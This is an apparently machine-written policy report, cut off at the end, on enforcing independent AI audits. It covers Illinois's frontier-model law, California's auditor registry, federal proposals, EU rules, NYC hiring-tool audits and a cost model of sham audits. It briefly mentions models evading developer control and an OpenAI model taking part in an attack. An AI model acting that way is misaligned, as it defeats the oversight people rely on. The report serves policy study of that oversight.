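# Enforcing mandated independent audits of AI systems through funding conditions

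## What is a mandated independent audit, and which AI laws require one?

An independent audit is a structured examination of an AI system or its developer against stated criteria, by someone outside the organisation under examination. Banks and listed companies have been independently audited for generations, but AI developers mostly have not, and until recently they decided for themselves whether to allow it. An audit mandate is a legal duty to have an independent audit done. New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, is an early example, and in July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to impose such a duty on the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models.

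The auditee is the organisation whose system or conduct the auditor examines. The administering agency is the public body responsible for making sure auditees comply with the mandate. In Illinois, this is the state's emergency management agency. A funder is a public or private body, such as a science ministry or the operator of a national supercomputer, that gives money or computing time and can attach terms to it. A funding condition is a term that a recipient must meet to receive or keep that support.

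A legislature can easily pass an audit mandate, but checking compliance every year takes staff and expertise, and an agency short of both may never ask a company for its report. Funders could help because they already read applications and often release money in instalments, so they can withhold money until the recipient produces an audit. None of the laws described below makes funding conditional on an audit, and they rely instead on fines, publicity or goodwill.

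A law that requires audits can still produce sham audits, which satisfy the paperwork without any serious examination. A measure that ensures audits take place may do nothing to make their findings more credible, and may make them less credible by creating demand for cheap reports.

### Auditing a model and auditing a company

An auditor can examine what a system does. For a chatbot, that might mean sending it thousands of requests for help with a nerve agent or a computer intrusion, then counting how often it complies and judging how useful the help would be. For a hiring tool, it might mean comparing selection rates between groups of applicants. A second auditor with the same tests and access could in principle reproduce the findings.

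An auditor can also check whether a company follows its own safety plan. Large developers now publish these plans, which the recent statutes call frontier AI frameworks. A plan typically lists the dangerous capabilities the company will test for, the level of capability that triggers extra safeguards, and the people who must approve a release. A compliance auditor looks for evidence that staff followed the plan, such as test logs, dated approvals and interviews, without judging the plan itself.

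The two kinds of audit can reach opposite conclusions about the same company. If a developer follows a weak plan fully and releases a dangerous model, the auditor would be right to report full compliance. A developer may also release a harmless model after ignoring half of a strict plan.

US legislators have so far leaned towards holding companies to their own plans. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, which inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, and the field moves so fast that detailed rules could lock in bad policy. The law therefore lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose it, and gives public bodies ways to verify the disclosures. An audit of compliance with the company's plan fits this scheme, but its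 weakness is that the company writes the criteria it is audited against.

### What a mandate depends on

An audit mandate is useful only if the law places the duty on the right organisations, a qualified auditor takes the work, and the auditor gets access to the relevant systems and records. The auditor must then report usable findings, someone with authority must read the report, and the auditee must face consequences if the report is bad or missing.

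Legislators may drop an audit requirement before a bill becomes law. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but this requirement was removed along with other parts of the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Even if a requirement is enacted, its definitions can exempt organisations that should be audited. The frontier laws use thresholds of computing power and revenue, so a developer just under either threshold does not need an audit, however risky its model.

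Qualified auditors are scarce, and they cannot work without the developers' cooperation. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing in the autumn of 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

An auditor needs access to more than documents, and one who sees only what the company has selected will tend to confirm the company's account. Auditing a model's behaviour also requires the model itself and a great deal of computing time to run it. METR investigated an attack in which an OpenAI model took part, known as the Hugging Face incident after a site that hosts AI models. The investigation used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, as The Next Web reported in *California is deciding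 who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the credits free, and the model METR used for the work came from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. None of this proves that the findings were wrong. But few nonprofits could have paid that bill, and an investigator who cannot afford the work without a gift from the company being audited is in an awkward position.

An audit report can fail because it is vague or because the auditee redacts the important parts before anyone else sees it. Even a good report can fail if nobody at the receiving office reads it. This last failure is the easiest to overlook, since statutes usually specify where a report must go but not what should happen after it arrives.

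The last step is the penalty for skipping the audit. A company that thinks only about money will pay the fine if it is smaller than either the price of the audit or the money the company would lose if an honest audit embarrassed it.

If each of the six steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about 53% of mandated audits (0.9 multiplied by itself six times) would get all the way from duty to consequence. The 90% figure is invented, and assuming independence is optimistic because weakness in the last steps can weaken the earlier ones. A company that expects nobody to read the report has an incentive to hire the cheapest auditor and grant as little access as it can.

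### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the strongest audit mandate for frontier AI in the United States. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill's engrossed text, printed before he signed it, sets out the scheme in detail.

The Illinois law requires audits only of large frontier developers. A frontier developer is one that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish some basic facts about each new model but do not need an audit. The revenue threshold matters for funding conditions because companies that large rarely depend on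 grants. The organisations that do, such as university groups and young firms using donated computing time, almost all fall outside the Illinois audit requirement.

The act targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover bias or ordinary malfunctions.

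A large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with one section of the act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, review it yearly, and publish a transparency report with each new model. The developer must also send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the mandatory audit doesn't cover them. The audit provisions don't require the auditor to test a model. The auditor checks the company's compliance, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework would pass.

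The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who know frontier-model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may limit note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read the material on its premises.

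The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail and describe the audit method, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the law. The developer may redact what it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain why as far as those concerns permit.

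DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's reading of the statute, found no provision that explicitly gives any state body a right to see the unredacted report. The engrossed text exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the state from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected that officials might obtain one. An attorney general who had already sued could presumably demand the unredacted report in the litigation, but an official still deciding whether to sue would have to start from the developer's redacted copy.

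The weakest step is the review of audit reports. The act requires the agency and the attorney general to review reports of critical safety incidents, but not audit reports. Starting in January 2029, the agency must report every year to the legislature and the governor on incidents, other information it considers relevant, and recommended changes to the law. It may include audit findings but is not required to. The 30-day period for publication also starts only when the developer receives the audit report, and the engrossed text sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver it.

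A missing audit should still be fairly easy to spot. From January 2027, every large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the agency, which must publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can compare that list with the reports on the companies' websites. A poor audit would be much harder to detect because the evidence that could reveal it is in the redacted passages or the auditor's notes.

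Only the attorney general can sue over a missing audit, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and may reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The agency can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, but not for a missing audit. The maximum first penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company required to have an audit, with revenue just above $500 million, and a negligible share for the largest developers. If each missed year counted as one violation, a developer that skipped its audit four years in a row would owe at most $10 million. The lawsuit and the press coverage might well worry such a company more than the penalty.

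No public money is at stake in the Illinois scheme. The agency charges large frontier developers a proportional share of the cost of administering the act. These fees give it a budget for reading reports, though it can choose whether to read them.

### California: rules for auditors, no duty to hire one

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to have an audit. Under AB 1405, nobody in California may sell or conduct a covered AI audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The companion bill's definition, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, describes a covered audit as an examination of the controls, processes or systems for an AI model "that are necessary for compliance with state law". Here too, the audit mainly concerns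 the company's compliance and, to a lesser extent, the model's behaviour.

SB 813, now Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), adds a voluntary upper tier. An auditor can apply to the same agency to be designated an independent verification organisation by demonstrating expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the measures for doing so. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

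Developers have one modest reason to hire these auditors anyway. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the developer had an audit is relevant to the case but not conclusive. How much protection that gives will depend on the courts. The Government Operations Agency oversees the auditors, and under AB 1405 it can investigate them, remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, so the agency has no list of developers that should have had one, and a company that never commissions one loses no public money.

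An executive order of 18 September 2026 brought the timetable forward, and the criteria for verification organisations are now due by 1 May 2027. Mondaq's analysis gives two different deadlines for opening the register, May and December 2027. The order also asked a group of experts to propose stronger measures, which they did in mid-November. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), calls for state-set baseline standards and compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, from UA.News, reports that licensed verifiers would give regulators their unredacted findings. That would close the largest gap in the Illinois act. All of these measures need legislation, and California's legislators can introduce new bills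 from 7 December.

CalMatters reports that one of the experts' proposals would add a surcharge to the fees AI companies pay auditors and use the proceeds for CalCompute, a planned public cloud meant to widen access to computing power. A funding condition would instead make access to CalCompute depend on an audit, but the published summaries of the recommendations don't suggest such a condition.

### The White House accord and the federal bill

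The US federal government has so far produced a pledge and a bill. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord with four layers of control. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The accord leaves open that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

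The companies that matter most have committed to an outside audit, which could start well before the Illinois duty does, but nothing in the accord makes the audit enforceable. Trump called the accord morally binding, but the National Law Review points out that it is not legally binding and names no agency to supervise it. It sets no penalties, auditor qualifications or testing method, and it does not require the companies to publish the auditors' findings. Each company's own board checks compliance, and no federal contract or grant depends on the outcome.

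The bill began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months to check compliance with their safety plans. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a year without an audit could cost a developer $365 million, compared with $1 million for a first offence in Illinois. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would oversee the scheme with $300 million over three years.

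The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. They put the audit provisions in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July and which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, large frontier developers would undergo annual audits of compliance with their own frameworks, much as in Illinois, while very large ones, with higher revenue and spending on development, would face continuing assessment by licensed verification organisations. Those organisations would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve acceptable levels of protection against catastrophe, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

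That is a much harder question than whether staff followed the plan, and asking it partly fixes the problem of letting the auditee write its own criteria. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers this the bill's main strength, because the law can stay free of technical detail while the verifiers keep up with the technology. However, this approach requires somebody to decide what counts as acceptable.

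An official of the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. The US attorney general could sue for penalties, and so could state attorneys general who had opted in to the reporting system, so the mandate would have more potential enforcers than Illinois's does. But the bill is not law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was reworking it, with new audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors, and might go ahead without Obernolte. If Congress passes a similar bill, the Illinois agency could designate it as a substitute for the state law's requirements, but only if the federal audits are at least substantially equivalent.

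The draft and the bill would enforce audits with fines, and neither makes payments to developers depend on an audit. A presidential order of December 2025 does attach a condition to federal funding, but it applies to states and discourages them from regulating AI. The order told the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, Broadband Breakfast reports.

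### Outside checks in the European Union

The European Union has the most established audit duty that touches AI, though it applies to platforms. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers their duties under the act, including assessing and reducing the risks from their recommendation algorithms. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will respond to each recommendation. Platforms must send the audit reports to the European Commission and the national regulator, and publish them with confidential passages removed. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Unlike the Illinois scheme, this one has a supervisor with its own investigators and a penalty that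 grows with the company. It does not involve public money, and the largest platforms pay the Commission a supervision fee.

The EU's AI Act requires outside assessment for only some high-risk AI systems. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring, self-certify, meaning they assess and declare their own compliance without an outside check. A notified body, which is a private or public assessor approved by a national authority, must examine certain biometric systems when the provider has not fully applied recognised technical standards. AI that forms part of a product already subject to outside certification, such as many medical devices, goes through that product's existing procedure. National market-surveillance authorities enforce the rules through fines and by removing products from sale, not through conditions on grants.

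When the act was adopted in 2024, its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and its rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

### Whether anyone knows how to do these audits

Critics of mandates object that nobody has yet agreed what a competent audit of frontier safety consists of. The Illinois requirement to follow generally accepted auditing standards borrows a phrase from financial auditing, where it refers to a definite body of rules backed by a professional institute. Frontier safety has neither. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge. It reports that tests that reliably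 measure what assessors want to measure remain notoriously hard to build, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most or how they would arise. Even people who want mandates concede much of this. Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, admits in its Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the field is nowhere near the science that serious oversight needs.

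Without a standard, two auditors can examine the same developer, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the law. The developer can then hire the more lenient one, and a regulator who suspects a sham audit has no benchmark to judge it against.

Supporters of mandates reply that professions and standards have often formed after the law created a demand for them. Their usual example is financial auditing, and its history largely supports them. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act required companies to appoint auditors in 1844, ten years before Edinburgh's accountants obtained the profession's first royal charter. But many early auditors were shareholders with no training, and Parliament dropped the general requirement in 1856 and did not restore it until 1900. In the United States, Congress required independent accountants to certify the accounts of companies offering securities to the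 public in 1933. The accountants' institute adopted its formal list of auditing standards only in the late 1940s, after the McKesson & Robbins fraud of 1938 revealed that auditors were certifying inventories without inspecting them. Standards followed more quickly under the Digital Services Act. The Commission issued detailed rules on audit method the year after the law passed, and the first reports came out in 2024.

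This could happen again in Illinois. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half from enactment to build the expertise. California's register and designation of verifiers may help by giving would-be auditors something to qualify for.

The precedents support a narrower claim than mandate advocates usually make. Demand produced standards in finance, but slowly, and in the United States largely because of a scandal. Accountants also started out agreeing on what they were checking, since double-entry bookkeeping was centuries old by 1844 and everyone knew what a false balance was. Nothing comparable exists for judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Demand alone may also not be enough, because auditors have little reason to compete on anything except price if no official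 reads their reports.

The objection also applies more to some audits than to others. Checking whether a company followed its own written procedures is ordinary assurance work, with general professional standards that large accounting firms have already used for audits under the Digital Services Act. The Illinois audit is therefore feasible in 2028, whether or not it is worthwhile. The lack of standards is a serious problem for testing a model's dangerous capabilities or deciding whether a safety plan is good enough, and the FRONTIER Act's upper tier would depend on that judgment. A funder writing a condition today could ask for a compliance audit and know roughly what it would get, but it would have to specify the tests if it wanted evidence about the model itself.

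## What happened when New York City required audits of hiring tools?

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from screening applicants with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Researchers and state officials have since found that few employers have published audits, that many of the published audits reveal little about bias, and that the city agency that enforces the law has overlooked both problems.

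### What employers must do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which includes the final rules, covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or recommend people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. These are typically tools such as software that ranks CVs. An employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs pages of its website, along with the date it began using the tool. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

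The auditor calculates how often the tool advances applicants of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median of the whole sample. The auditor may not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and may not have a job at, or a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which administers the law, says that auditors do not need the department's approval. The guide also explains that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result. They may publish it and keep using the tool, as long as they comply with ordinary discrimination law.

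An employer faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. Unlike the Illinois penalties for frontier developers, that would be a serious sum for many employers, but it would deter them only if they expected the city to catch them.

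### Employers decide whether they are covered

The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which the rules define narrowly. A tool meets this definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence, including a person's decision.

Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in choosing whom to interview, a recruiter's impression 35% and qualifications 25%. The law applies because the score counts for more than any other criterion. If the employer keeps the same software and applicants but cuts the score's weight to 35% and raises the recruiter's impression to 40%, the law no longer applies unless the score can overrule the recruiter.

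Only the employer knows these weights, if it has ever set any, and outsiders cannot estimate how much its recruiters rely on a score. The employer does not have to file the weights with the city, and Wright and colleagues point out that the law offers no formal way to challenge an employer that considers itself exempt. By contrast, the Illinois law on frontier models depends on computing power and revenue, which outsiders can at least estimate.

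Most employers lease these tools from vendors, and employers and their auditors usually lack direct access to the vendor's model and training data. Yet the law requires only employers to get an audit, partly because the city has no authority over software companies based elsewhere.

### Counting the audits

Early searches found few audit results. Soon after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that tips and searches had uncovered results from five companies. Wright and colleagues found reports from 14 employers and five vendors within a month of the start of enforcement. The large gap between these counts suggests that the reports were hard to find.

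Wright and colleagues then drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up largely of companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates, and 155 students looked for audit reports and notices to applicants as job seekers would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching the company's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed, which turned up two more audits. In total, 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) a notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

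Wright and colleagues did not call the 5% rate mass lawbreaking, because an outsider cannot tell which of the employers with no visible audit are breaking the law. Such an employer may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have had an audit done and kept it private, or posted it somewhere the students did not look. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied, but they could not calculate a compliance rate for covered employers because nobody knows how many are covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

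There is some evidence of outright violations. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it, though the interviews do not show how common this was. One employer took down a report with unfavourable figures for two groups, but it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Employers have a motive to hide a bad audit, because a federal regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer can use a published one as evidence, and a discrimination suit can cost far more than the city's fines.

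A longer search produced a similar result. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching, and by early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits, each for a particular tool and type of job. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. They compared this with an industry estimate that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. That comparison probably exaggerates the shortfall, since a company can track applications without using software to score or rank applicants.

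The renewal figures are stronger evidence of noncompliance. Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 to a report from 2024. The organisations that lapsed had already published one audit, so they must have known about the law. But some may have stopped using the tool, and some were vendors, which have no legal duty to publish anything.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers were avoiding automated hiring tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. An employer may therefore have no audit because the law led it to avoid the tools, although applicants gain only if human recruiters are less biased than the software.

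A funder would start with better information than the city has, because it knows who its recipients are. It could require each one to submit either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Recipients that signed the statement would still be certifying themselves, and a loose definition of "covered tool" would still let them claim an exemption, but a recipient that submitted neither document would clearly be in breach.

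### What the published audits measured

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most successful group. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The men's impact ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the women's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The women's ratio is exactly 0.8, so it would not fall below that threshold. Local Law 144 sets no threshold of its own.

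Now suppose that another 20 people applied without stating their sex. The auditor must report how many there were but leaves them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far such people could move a ratio by assuming that all of them belonged to one group and that the other groups' rates stayed the same. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants advanced and *x* applicants are unrecorded, the group's selection rate could be as low as *s*/(*n* + *x*), if none of the *x* advanced, or as high as (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), if all of them did. For the women in the example, this gives:

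| The 20 applicants of unrecorded sex | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 40/100 = 40% | 0.80 |
| All women, none advanced | 40/120 = 33% | 0.67 |
| All women, all advanced | 60/120 = 50% | 1.00 |

Adding just one rejected woman whose sex was not recorded would lower the ratio to 0.79 (40/101 divided by 0.5), which is below the threshold. If the people who withheld their sex resembled those who stated it, the ratio would stay at 0.8. The auditor cannot know whether they did, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection forbids auditors to infer missing data on sex or race.

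Missing data can distort the ratios for small groups even more. In one of the city's own examples of a proper audit, 18 of 41 Native American or Alaska Native applicants advance, for a ratio of 0.85, and another 250 people have no recorded sex or race. If just three of them were Native American applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio would fall to 0.79. The auditor could also have omitted this group's ratio, because the rules allow that for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

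Gerchick and colleagues found such gaps in 83% of the audits they collected. Some applicants' sex or race was missing, and several audits had far more applicants with missing data than with complete data. If all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If they instead had the same demographic mix as the other applicants, the figure falls to 28%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools discriminate, but even the lower one means that a breach of the four-fifths rule cannot be ruled out for more than a quarter of the ratios.

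About 16% of the reports relied on artificial test data rather than the tool's real decisions. An auditor may use such data when there are too few past applicants, and the department has set no requirements for it. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores put roughly half of every group above the median, so the ratios will be close to 1 however the tool scores real applicants. The department's guide does not forbid this, though it is close to a sham audit.

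Three quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, but auditors may pool data from many employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the report. Measuring a scoring tool at the median can also miss uneven treatment of groups among the top scorers, which matters if an employer interviews only the top 5%.

Wright and colleagues analysed 13 distinct reports and found that only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. Auditors in the companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. This contrast would be expected if employers mostly published favourable audits, but it does not prove that they did. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits in their larger collection. That is compatible with the finding by Wright and colleagues, because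 a single audit can contain dozens of ratios.

Auditors and vendors often drew more confident conclusions than the data supported. One auditor gave passing marks even to tools for which most applicants' demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool. A funder that required only an audit meeting the city's rules would have had to accept most of these reports.

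### What the city agency missed

The department could have caught some of these faults by reading the audits closely. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, examined the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. The comptroller judged the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

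The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's general enquiry line. The city misrouted 75% of them, and they never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Cunningham and Witt (2026) write in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department had received very few complaints and had not checked whether 311 was losing them. The low number was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Even a working phone line might have brought in few complaints, because applicants often do not know that a tool has screened them.

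The comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published audits. They found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting, where the department had found one problem. DLA Piper reports that the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

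No tribunal has confirmed these 17 violations, and one company may account for several of them, so they do not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The department picked the companies from lists published by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so every company in the sample had posted an audit. The comparison is good evidence that the department read audits badly, but it does not cover employers that posted none. According to the comptroller's notice, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing.

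Timko and Schmidt write for the blog of DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The firm gains if employers expect stricter enforcement, but its account of the comptroller's main findings matches DLA Piper's.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the comptroller concluded that it could act without a complaint and rarely did. The comptroller's reading seems right, because the law allows the city's lawyers to bring any appropriate action to correct a violation and does not mention complaints. The department blamed a shortage of resources.

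### The department's reply and enforcement in 2026

In its reply to the comptroller, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, review audits more rigorously and check each year whether employers renew them. But it declined to study why so few people complain, develop ways to find violations without complaints, or fully investigate the possible violations the comptroller had identified. This undermines its claim about the evidence, because an agency that relies on complaints would see few violations, even if they were common, when most may never be reported.

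The department has since become much more active. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner and took a more aggressive approach to enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450. In September 2026 Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million, to help build cases. That autumn, the department also issued a policy statement warning companies against using algorithms in ways that harm consumers or workers.

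It is less clear that any of this has affected enforcement of the audit law. The department's biggest settlement of the year, $131.5 million from DoorDash in September, concerned delivery workers' pay. WilmerHale cites Local Law 144 as one of the laws the department enforces but names no penalty under it. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. The comptroller found that such actions had been rare and that the department had not checked whether employers fixed the problems. In August 2026 Cunningham and Witt were still warning employers that enforcement could tighten quickly if the department carried out the comptroller's recommendations.

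The new data scientists could check the arithmetic and data in published audits, which would address much of what the comptroller found. Finding employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt is harder, because the department would have to ask them how they weigh a tool's score. Levine could subpoena that information, but the department had refused in its reply to the comptroller to set up a process for finding such employers.

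## How does a funding condition change the incentive to be audited?

An employer in New York that skips its bias audit pays a fine only if the city notices and acts, and in the law's first two years the city rarely did either. Under a funding condition, the recipient gets no money until it hands over an audit report, so the funder does not have to look for offenders. A simple model with invented figures illustrates how much this changes the recipient's incentive to be audited.

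### A fine compared with a withheld grant

Suppose the law requires a company to have its AI system audited. The audit costs $200,000, and the company expects to lose another $300,000 on average from what an honest auditor would find, through repairs, delayed sales or lawsuits. If it skips the audit, the administering agency has a 2% chance of catching it and imposing a $500,000 fine. A company that cares only about money will have the audit if

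audit cost + expected loss from findings < chance of detection × fine.

Complying costs $500,000 and the expected fine is only $10,000, so the company skips the audit. With a 2% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $25 million to make complying cheaper. Better detection alone would not be enough, because even if detection were certain, the $500,000 fine would only equal the cost of complying.

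Now suppose a funder offers the company a $5 million grant on the condition that it files an audit report. The funder will always notice a missing report, but it may pay anyway. If the chance of withholding the money is *w*, skipping the audit costs the company *w* × $5 million on average. That exceeds $500,000 when *w* is above 10%, so a genuine audit is then better for the company than no audit.

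### Adding a sham audit

The company may be able to meet the condition more cheaply with a sham audit. Suppose the sham costs $50,000 and reveals nothing, so it leads to no repairs or lawsuits. If the funder accepts every report it receives, the company saves $450,000 by choosing a sham audit over a genuine one, no matter how strict the funder is about missing reports.

A genuine audit is worthwhile for the company only if the funder detects sham audits and acts on them. Suppose the funder withholds the grant in half of the cases where it finds a sham, perhaps because recipients dispute its judgement. If it detects a share *d* of shams, a sham costs the company an average of $50,000 + *d* × 0.5 × $5 million. A genuine audit, at $500,000, is cheaper only when *d* is above 18%.

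A funding condition can therefore get companies to file audit reports without getting them to commission genuine audits. If the funder also withholds funding half the time when a report is missing, but detects only 5% of sham audits, the company's expected cost is $2.5 million with no audit, $500,000 with a genuine one and $175,000 with a sham. Companies in this position would all file sham reports, and a funder that only counted reports would record full compliance.

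Both thresholds depend heavily on the size of the grant:

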